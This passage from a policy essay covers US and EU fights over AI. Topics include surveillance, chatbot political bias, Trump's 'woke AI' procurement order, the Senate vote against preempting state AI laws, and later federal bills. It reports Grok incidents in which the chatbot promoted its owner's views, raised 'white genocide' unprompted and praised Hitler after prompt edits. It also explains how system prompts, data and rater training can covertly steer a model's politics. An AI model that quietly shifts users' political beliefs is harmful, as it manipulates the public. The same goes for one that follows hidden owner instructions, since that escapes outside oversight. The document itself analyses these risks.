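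Catastrophic AI risk was more relevant to this dispute than to the fight over Section 702. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because AI could act unreliably with nobody in control. Such weapons could also remove one of the oldest obstacles to a coup, soldiers who can refuse orders. Yet neither of Anthropic's limits would slow the development of superintelligence or require anyone to test it. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank that backed the Pentagon even cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats advanced AI poses to the world when it urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

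### The European plan to scan private messages

A similar alliance has formed in the European Union. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would let authorities order messaging services to scan their users' private messages. Software would look for known abuse images, and AI classifiers would estimate whether a new image or conversation was abusive. On encrypted services, the scanning would probably have to happen on the user's phone before the message was sent. The proposal depends on AI because no police force could read that many messages.

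Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament from the Pirate Party, led much of the opposition to what critics called "chat control". In Germany, the Greens, the Left party, the liberal Free Democrats and the far-right Alternative for Germany all opposed it. In November 2023, the Parliament took the position that scanning should target only people under reasonable suspicion and exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish conservative, led the negotiations on that text.

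National governments were harder to persuade. Such a law needs the support of 15 of the 27 states in the Council, representing 65% of the EU's population, so a few large countries can block it. In October 2025 Jens Spahn, the parliamentary leader of Germany's governing Christian Democrats, compared the scanning to opening everyone's letters as a precaution. Germany, with nearly a fifth of the EU's population, refused its support, and Denmark, which chaired the talks, called off a planned vote. The opponents had won over a mainstream party in government, which the American alliance rarely manages.

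In November 2025, the governments agreed on a version that would let companies continue scanning messages but not require them to. That satisfies people who mainly fear the state, but it does less for people who distrust firms such as Meta as much as the police, because those firms would decide whether to scan.

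## Political control over what chatbots say

Conservatives and progressives both fear that whoever controls a popular chatbot could quietly shift the political beliefs of millions of people. In the fights over surveillance, the two sides usually distrusted the same federal agencies. Here, conservatives suspect the staff of AI companies and the Democratic officials who put pressure on them, while progressives suspect the Trump administration and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Both fears resemble Hadshar's story about Apex and Paradox, in which AI advisers persuade the public to accept a merger.

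### How to steer a model's politics

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers decide what goes into the collection, so they could leave out some newspapers and repeat others, which would make the model more likely to express certain political opinions. This method is slow and clumsy. Retraining a large model takes months and a lot of money, and excluding a website because it leans left on taxes may also remove the best source on plumbing.

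Developers then train the model on people's judgements. Raters compare two answers to the same question, a second model learns to score answers as the raters would, and the developers adjust the chatbot to earn high scores. This can considerably amplify a slight political lean among the raters, even if nobody intends it. In the usual method, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters choose the more left-wing answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is about 0.41. Training pushes the chatbot towards multiplying its odds of giving that answer by e^(gap/β), where β limits how far the chatbot may move from its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the multiplier is about 58. A chatbot that gave each answer half the time before this training would end up giving the left-wing one about 98% of the time.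 Developers usually stop before training goes that far.

Some companies also write a document describing how a model should behave and have another model grade its answers against it. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Whoever edits such a document can change the model's politics without hiring human raters. If the company publishes the document, though, outsiders can check whether the model follows it.

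The quickest way to change what a chatbot says is to edit its system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation and that users normally don't see. An engineer can change it for all users in minutes. Companies can also filter a model's answers or choose which websites it searches, and a firm that resells the model can add its own instructions. A government can influence all of this by refusing to buy models that don't meet its conditions.

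### The conservative case

Conservatives' suspicion goes back to social media. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration, alleging that it had coerced platforms into removing posts about subjects such as COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Officials may tell a company that a post is false, but may not threaten to punish the company for leaving it up. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it never decided whether officials had coerced the platforms. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that a particular official had caused a platform to restrict their posts and would probably do so again, and the platforms had their own reasons to moderate. The three dissenters repeated the trial judge's phrase "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", which the Louisiana Attorney General's office still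 quotes.

Meanwhile, the House Judiciary Committee, led by the Republican Jim Jordan, had been collecting companies' internal documents. One staff report, which the committee summarised in *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), accused the White House of coercing Facebook, Google and Amazon into censoring posts, videos and books. It argued that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their rules in response by the end of 2021. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, confirmed part of this in a letter to Jordan in August 2024. He wrote that the pressure had been wrong, but that the decisions to remove posts had been the company's own.

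*Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, by Hageman, a Republican congresswoman from Wyoming, describes two more reports, both about AI, from a subcommittee she sat on. The first, from February 2024, criticised the National Science Foundation for giving researchers millions of dollars to develop AI tools that could censor speech "at scale". The second, from December 2024, warned that officials now wanted to control AI itself. These are one party's reports, and a grant to build a tool doesn't show that anybody used it to silence people. But the worry behind them is reasonable. Unlike a moderator, who deletes a post that somebody has already written, a model that has learned to avoid an opinion never writes it, and the user can't tell that anything is missing.

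In March 2025 Jordan asked sixteen AI companies for their communications with the Biden administration about suppressing content, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025). Musk's xAI was not among them. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reported that the request stopped at 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. Jordan has since subpoenaed OpenAI about speech rules in places such as the European Union, Britain and Brazil, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). In the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), he reminded ten companies, this time including xAI, to hand over their communications with European officials. A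 committee concerned about official pressure in general would also ask for the companies' communications with the current administration.

Conservatives also have evidence of political bias in the models themselves. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites three studies that found a left-wing slant in how language models discuss American politics. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew America's founders and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without government pressure to do so, and it explained that it had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense.

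### The order on "woke AI"

Trump responded with an executive order on 23 July 2025. He said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is narrower. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace. It also describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as "an existential threat to reliable AI", using "existential threat" in a different sense from the AI safety movement.

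Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The first requires models to be accurate and admit uncertainty. The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That exception makes the second principle partly a transparency rule, because a vendor can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. A vendor that fails to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

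Trump's budget director set out the details in December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He tells agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, filters, bias test results and any changes made to satisfy another government, if they think they need them. They therefore don't have to ask for the system prompt, which is the easiest way for a company to change a model's politics. Vought exempts national security systems, though he encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. His memo expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

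The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, then spent most of 2026 weakening its own version. Its March draft named DEI as a forbidden dogma and let the government test models against undisclosed benchmarks. The law firm Baker Botts warned that officials might treat ordinary tests for demographic bias, which some state laws increasingly require, as ideological content. The June draft dropped the mention of DEI and promised vendors written notice and a chance to fix problems, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause became mandatory on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause mostly abandons the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements, and requires only "reasonable efforts" at accuracy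 and objectivity. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause doesn't define, and suspend the model at any time.

After its recent dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon kept the original principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported its instructions to buyers on 23 October. Compliance is mandatory, and a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials may adapt the wording to each purchase, which is practical but means that two companies could face different standards. Lyskawa (2026) also reports this concern in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*.

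### Grok and the progressive case

Progressives' main example is Grok. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Musk, who grew up there, had often made similar claims. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and began publishing Grok's prompts.

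The following month, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had recently been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk replied that this was false and that he was working on it. In early July, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software change that had restored old instructions and made Grok imitate the posts it was answering. xAI released a new version the same week, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as Israel.

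Musk's reply in June is the best evidence that an owner wanted to change his product's politics, because he said so publicly. Nobody seems to have planned the praise of Hitler. The February and May changes suited Musk's views, but outsiders can't check who made them. xAI's explanation is about as worrying as the accusation, because if it is true, a single employee with access to one text file changed what a chatbot told the public about politics without having to persuade any colleagues.

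Six days after the Hitler posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Trump signed his order nine days later. The order gives three examples of model bias, including the pictures of historical figures, but none involves Grok.

Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, pointed out this kind of omission in letters to AI companies. His letters cite Grok's May 2025 statement that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". This is weak evidence, because chatbots' accounts of their own training are unreliable. Markey called the order "patently unconstitutional" and urged the companies to fight it. He and other progressives fear that, to please the president, companies will adjust the models everyone uses. This would be hard to detect, for the same reason that worries conservatives.

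### The order as pressure on speech

Civil-liberties groups and free-market researchers object that the order is itself a state attempt to control speech. FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan* reported several early reactions. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that the government may choose what it buys, but may not use that power to punish a publisher for offering AI services whose ideas it dislikes. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, called neutrality "an impossible standard". Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics warned that federal buying can influence how companies, especially smaller ones that depend on government customers, design their products. Like libertarians who oppose licensing, these critics worry about how much officials could do with their discretion.

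Walsh's distinction has support in constitutional law. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS abroad. The government may set conditions on the work it pays for, but it may not use the money to control what the recipient says elsewhere. By that reasoning, an agency may reject a chatbot that gives its staff slanted answers, but may not blacklist a company for the chatbot it offers to the public.

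In practice, it may be hard to keep changes made for federal users out of the public model. A vendor can write a separate system prompt for federal users without affecting anyone else. But if it has to change the training data or the instructions to raters, it will probably change the public model too, because training a separate model for one customer is expensive. The order doesn't specify which method to use.

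The order's two principles can also conflict, which strengthens Hauser's objection. Most academic economists think that tax cuts don't pay for themselves and that rent control doesn't improve the supply of affordable housing. A truthful model will therefore annoy many Republicans on the first subject and many Democrats on the second. If an official treats one party's complaints as proof of bias, the vendor can satisfy that official only by making the model less accurate.

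The final civilian clause only partly eased these fears. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the clause left less opportunity for "political weaponization", but that an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supported testing models for bias but was uneasy about the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", since people disagree about what is ideological. A future Democratic administration could use the phrase against Grok.

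### What happens when people hear that a chatbot is biased

Accusations of bias, fair or not, also affect how people respond to a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Every participant believed at least one of six economic claims that most academic economists reject, including claims about tax cuts and rent control. Each then discussed one of these claims with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

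Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. A control group saw only a waiting screen. Another group read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read the same warning, along with true statements and a photograph that tied OpenAI's Sam Altman to that party. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

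| Group | Average fall in agreement with the false claim (scale of 0 to 4) | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 points | – |
| Warning about training data | 0.93 points | 23% |
| The same warning, with Altman's political ties | 0.86 points | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the strongest warning runs from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. The general caution, a reminder that AI can be wrong, made no measurable difference, so the partisan accusation seems to have mattered. DiGiuseppe and Robison also compared the transcripts and found that people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more.

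The warning worked on members of both parties. Its effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference between the parties of less than about 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than the strongest warning's average effect of 0.22.

People who had just read that ChatGPT favoured their opponents still changed their minds 72% as much as people who had read nothing. For anyone worried about concentrated power, this remaining effect matters more than the reduction. The model moved people towards what economists believe, but an owner with other aims might well get a similar result. Telling voters to be suspicious is therefore a weak defence, and it makes them harder to correct when the chatbot is right. Each participant had only one short conversation about economics with one model, and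 people who hear the accusation of bias every day for years may react differently.

### Rules that would bind both sides

A ban on official pressure would protect speakers on the left and the right, and both sides have supported it in court. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the American Civil Liberties Union represented the National Rifle Association, the gun-rights group, against a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to cut ties with it. The Supreme Court held unanimously in May 2024 that officials may not coerce companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

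Politicians have been less consistent. In March 2023, while Biden was president, House Republicans passed a bill to stop federal employees from using their positions to censor lawful speech. It was a party-line vote. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered federal officials not to abridge Americans' free speech, and six months later he signed the order on woke AI. In September 2025, his chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, compared the chairman to a mobster, but few of his colleagues were as blunt. A report from Cruz's committee, which mainly attacks Biden's officials, recommends more openness about what agencies tell private companies. It argues that unelected officials have too much power whoever is president, which would apply equally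 to Trump's officials.

The Trump administration did accept one binding limit. In March 2026 it settled the *Murthy* case by agreeing that the surgeon general's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency would not pressure platforms to suppress speech, according to The Daily Record's *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties* (2026). A White House spokesman told The Daily Signal that the administration would make sure Americans' First Amendment rights "are never impinged again". But Particle News reports that the settlement lasts ten years and protects only the plaintiffs' own accounts on five social networks. It restricts methods that conservatives associate with Biden, but it doesn't cover chatbots or bind the agencies that buy AI, so the administration kept its own methods.

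Published rules for models look more promising, because a company can follow them without anyone having to agree on what neutrality means. The July order already lets vendors comply through disclosure, but they disclose to an agency, and the public may never see the information. Progressives have also invoked the order. In August 2025, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of the federal government, partly because its record conflicted with Trump's demand for neutrality. This is some evidence of a shared standard, though each side has so far applied it only to the other's chatbot. The Biden and Trump administrations also differ on what bias means. Brookings contrasts Biden's AI order, which was concerned with unlawful discrimination, with Trump's view that efforts to address such discrimination are themselves the ideology to remove.

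xAI had started publishing Grok's prompts in May, so outsiders could read the "politically incorrect" instruction in July and see when the company deleted it. But publication did not stop the posts, and outsiders can't learn about training data or raters from a prompt. A fuller rule would add independent tests that give a model matching requests with the parties swapped, such as a speech praising a Democrat and then one praising a Republican. Vought's memo lets agencies ask vendors for the results of similar tests, so a Republican administration has already approved the idea.

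Most of these remedies would do little about catastrophic AI risk. A model could treat both parties fairly and still help someone build a bioweapon. One term in the final civilian clause is more relevant to that risk, because it requires contractors to tell the government within seven days if a change materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. Audits for secret loyalties would help with both catastrophic risk and political control, because they could also find an owner's political instructions. Neither the order nor the *Murthy* settlement requires such audits.

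## The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against blocking state AI laws

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from President Trump's budget bill a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Republican populists, progressive senators, unions and child-safety groups had all campaigned against the clause. The vote is weaker evidence of left-right cooperation on AI than it appears, because many senators voted yes only after the clause had already lost, and few of its opponents had mentioned concentrated power.

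### From a computer upgrade to broadband money

The ban first appeared in May 2025 in the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. House Republicans put it in a section about modernising federal computer systems (Sullivan, 2025). It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", a phrase broad enough to cover software that ranks job applicants. The section was only about 450 words long (Tuquero, 2025) and set no federal standard to replace the state laws.

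The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for it and later said she hadn't known it contained the ban. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that opposition to the ban only really picked up after the House vote.

Senate Republicans wanted to pass the ban through reconciliation, so it needed a connection to federal money. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who supported the ban, told Fortune (2025) that he wasn't sure it would survive Senate procedure. Ted Cruz turned it into a condition on grants from BEAD, a federal programme that funds broadband in places without it, so that states would have to choose between their AI laws and the money.

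The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states regulating AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that the wording still put the programme's entire $42 billion at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Many governors could have turned down an equal share of the $500 million, which is $10 million per state, but few could have refused an equal share of the $42 billion, which is about $840 million.

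### The governors' letter and the deal that collapsed

Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, learned of the ban after her legislature, which meets every two years, had finished its session. Texas had just passed a law to protect children from AI-related harm, and she would have had no chance to respond until 2027. She wrote an open letter asking the Senate to remove the ban from the budget bill. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, sent another letter, signed by 16 other Republican governors. They said they supported the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but not the ban. That gave Republican senators a way to oppose the ban without opposing the president's programme.

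Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, did much of the organising. It helped bring together more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators, and collect over 25,000 voter signatures. Forty state attorneys general also objected, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

On 29 June, Cruz tried to save the measure by making a deal with Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had been one of its main critics. They cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those that protect children or stop people from copying a musician's voice without permission. But a law lost its exemption if it placed an "undue" or "disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Laws that make a chatbot company check its users' ages or block certain conversations protect people by burdening the chatbot. A company could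 therefore have challenged almost any of these laws and left a judge to decide whether the burden was too great.

The coalition of 130 groups made this objection the next day in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of statements that Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee published. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the ban might still cover Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from AI imitations. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) said the new language fixed nothing. Steve Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, according to Woolf.

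Late on 30 June, Blackburn abandoned the deal. In a statement that CFO Dive reported, she called its wording "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She then joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision, with Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins as co-sponsors. The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. Only Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the ban.

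### Why so many senators voted yes

Cruz voted to delete his own measure, as MeriTalk noted. He blamed "outside interests" for the failure of the deal, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. He probably hadn't changed his mind, since he kept pressing for preemption. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies both parties, told Woolf that by about one in the morning "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Republicans who still liked the ban had nothing to gain by voting for it, and future opponents could have run ads saying they had tried to stop states from protecting children.

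A rough count of known opponents gives a better idea of the real opposition than the final vote. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 Democrats and allied independents needed four Republicans to delete the clause. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had rebelled, and News From The States expected Jerry Moran of Kansas to join them. Blackburn and Collins sponsored the amendment to delete the clause, and the Congressional Record also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a sponsor. With those seven, the clause would have lost by about 54 to 46. Some of the other 45 Republicans who voted yes probably disliked it too, since Axios (2025) reported worries among Republicans about their states' existing laws and broadband grants, but the final vote doesn't show how many.

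Very thin Republican majorities also helped the ban's opponents. The budget bill passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with Vice-President JD Vance breaking the tie, and then the House by 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy. Paul, Collins and Tillis voted against the bill for other reasons, so Republican leaders could not lose another of their senators. In the House, two more Republican defections would have defeated the bill, and Greene had said she would not vote for it again if it contained the ban. The leaders therefore had a strong reason to drop the ban, which mattered much less to them than the tax cuts.

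### What the opponents said

The opponents' statements are better evidence of what united them than the vote is. The table draws on the sources already named, as well as *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), from Marsha Blackburn's office, and *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, from Erie News Now.

| Opponent | Their words | Reason | Source |
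|---|---|---|---|
| Marjorie Taylor Greene, Republican representative | "a violation of state rights" | States' rights | Woolf |
| Seventeen Republican governors | "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens" | States' rights | Woolf |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | "only Congress, not state legislatures, can place safeguards on AI" | States' rights | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Angela Paxton, Republican state senator | "we don't beta-test on our kids" | Child protection | Woolf |
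| Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group | "the significant progress states have made to protect kids' well-being" | Child protection | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Marsha Blackburn, Republican senator | "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" | Child protection, distrust of technology companies | Marsha Blackburn's office |
| Ed Markey, Democratic senator | "pad the pockets of Big Tech billionaires" | Distrust of technology companies, child protection | Erie News Now |
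| Steve Bannon | "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade" | Distrust of technology companies | Woolf |
| Jonathan Skrmetti, Republican attorney general of Tennessee | "checks on what may well be the most powerful corporations in human history" | Distrust of technology companies, states' rights | Marsha Blackburn's office |
| International Longshore and Warehouse Union | "at a time when AI is rapidly disrupting jobs" | Jobs, states' rights | Senate Commerce Committee |

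Four of the ten attacked technology companies, but mostly for profiting at other people's expense or harming their customers. Only Skrmetti said the companies were dangerously powerful and somebody had to be able to check them. Bannon's statements elsewhere suggest he agrees, but on the night of the deal he complained about a decade without rules.

People who argued for states' rights also feared concentrated power, but in the federal government rather than in technology companies. The two fears can fit together, as they do in Skrmetti's statement, because a state that can regulate for itself is a check on both Congress and Google. That is probably the best case for seeing the campaign as an alliance against concentrated power. But Paxton and Common Sense Media didn't need that argument. Parents whose children had died after online harm also appealed to senators, and they didn't need it either.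 All of them could have opposed the ban just as firmly if many small companies had been making the chatbots.

None of the ten gave catastrophic AI risk as a reason. Greene came closest, warning in June that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and writing after the vote that "humans are safe for now" (quoted in The Markup, 2025). Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the central issue for the right was "man's place in the cosmos". Many religious conservatives believe that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. That belief could make them very receptive to warnings about superintelligence, but it has little to do with monopolies.

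The AI safety movement still gained something valuable from a campaign that hardly mentioned extinction, its main concern. States stayed free to regulate the developers of the most capable models, and California, New York and Illinois now have safety laws for such models, which the ban would have made unenforceable until 2035. A campaigner could reasonably accept an alliance in which nobody talks about extinction if it leaves room for laws like these.

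### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption point out that AI companies sell the same product everywhere. Moreno told Fortune that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. At a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, pointed to some laws that require a service to verify users' ages and others that restrict collecting or keeping the information it would use to do so. He added that inconsistent rules cost small companies the most and might drive some services out of a state.

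His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12%. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the association's assumptions. The state laws also conflict less than their number suggests, because a company can obey 20 similar disclosure laws by following the strictest.

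That last point gives conservatives a better argument for preemption. Since nobody trains a separate frontier model for each state, the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everyone, and voters in Texas have no say in what California decides. Libertarians don't all side with the states, either. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute describes the worry that a patchwork of laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time. State legislatures can coerce people too, so fear of government doesn't settle which level of government should set the rules.

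WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reported that the ban's backers also said AI companies needed it to compete with China. This would be a serious argument if state laws slowed the development of frontier models. But a law against deepfakes in election campaigns hardly slows that development, and the House text would have blocked such a law anyway. Both arguments support a national standard, or limits on what states may require of model developers, much better than they support ten years without rules from either Congress or the states.

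### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new preemption language. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, and Trump endorsed the idea. In early December, Scalise gave up and said that the defence bill wasn't the best place for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to the same alliance, which ranged from Bannon to Bernie Sanders and included child-safety groups and AI safety advocates.

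Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Cruz had tried to write the same pressure into the budget bill. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that by May 2026 several parts of the plan had stalled, including the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws.

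The administration has had some success without cancelling any law. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. Before a judge ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. Industry and the governor had wanted changes long before the lawsuits, so the administration wasn't solely responsible. But a state that expects years of litigation may back down even if it would probably win.

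In Utah, the White House pressured fellow Republicans over a state AI bill. The bill, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things affect a primary, but defying the White House on AI evidently didn't ruin his standing with Republican voters.

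### Trading state laws for federal ones

The alliance found preemption harder to resist when it came with something in return than when it was a plain ban. In March 2026, the White House and House Republicans planned to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. This was clever because child-safety groups had been among the strongest opponents of the ban. Yet the package that the House passed on 29 June, by 267 votes to 117, leaves in place state laws that are more protective, as *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) explains. It then ran into trouble in the Senate because it lacks a general duty for platforms to protect children from harm. SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill* reported that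 Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who wrote the Kids Online Safety Act with Blackburn, called the House version "dead in the Senate".

Blackburn was meanwhile reportedly leading Senate talks on a different exchange. Technology companies would get limits on state AI laws, and she would get the Kids Online Safety Act and protections for artists, according to Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules*. This was consistent with her position in 2025, when she said that states must be free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. Greene and the governors had wanted the same clause deleted, but they objected to Congress taking the states' powers at all, so a good law on children's safety wouldn't necessarily satisfy them.

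On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed another exchange in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and pay licensed outside auditors to check every six months that they are following those plans. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

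The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. That threshold is far below human extinction, but the last category includes the loss of control that the AI safety movement fears most. The people who defeated the ban in 2025 had not publicly demanded a similar rule.

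The bargain divided people who had opposed the ban. Steinhauser's group welcomed the draft's bipartisan authorship but rejected its preemption clause, and Public Citizen called the proposal disastrous, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, warned that companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court. At the December debate, Fiefia said he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. But he objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

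Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone version of the draft's audit and transparency requirements. The act would bar states from adding their own duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which were the core of Fiefia's bill in Utah. Eleven other bills from the package cleared the House Science Committee that month, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

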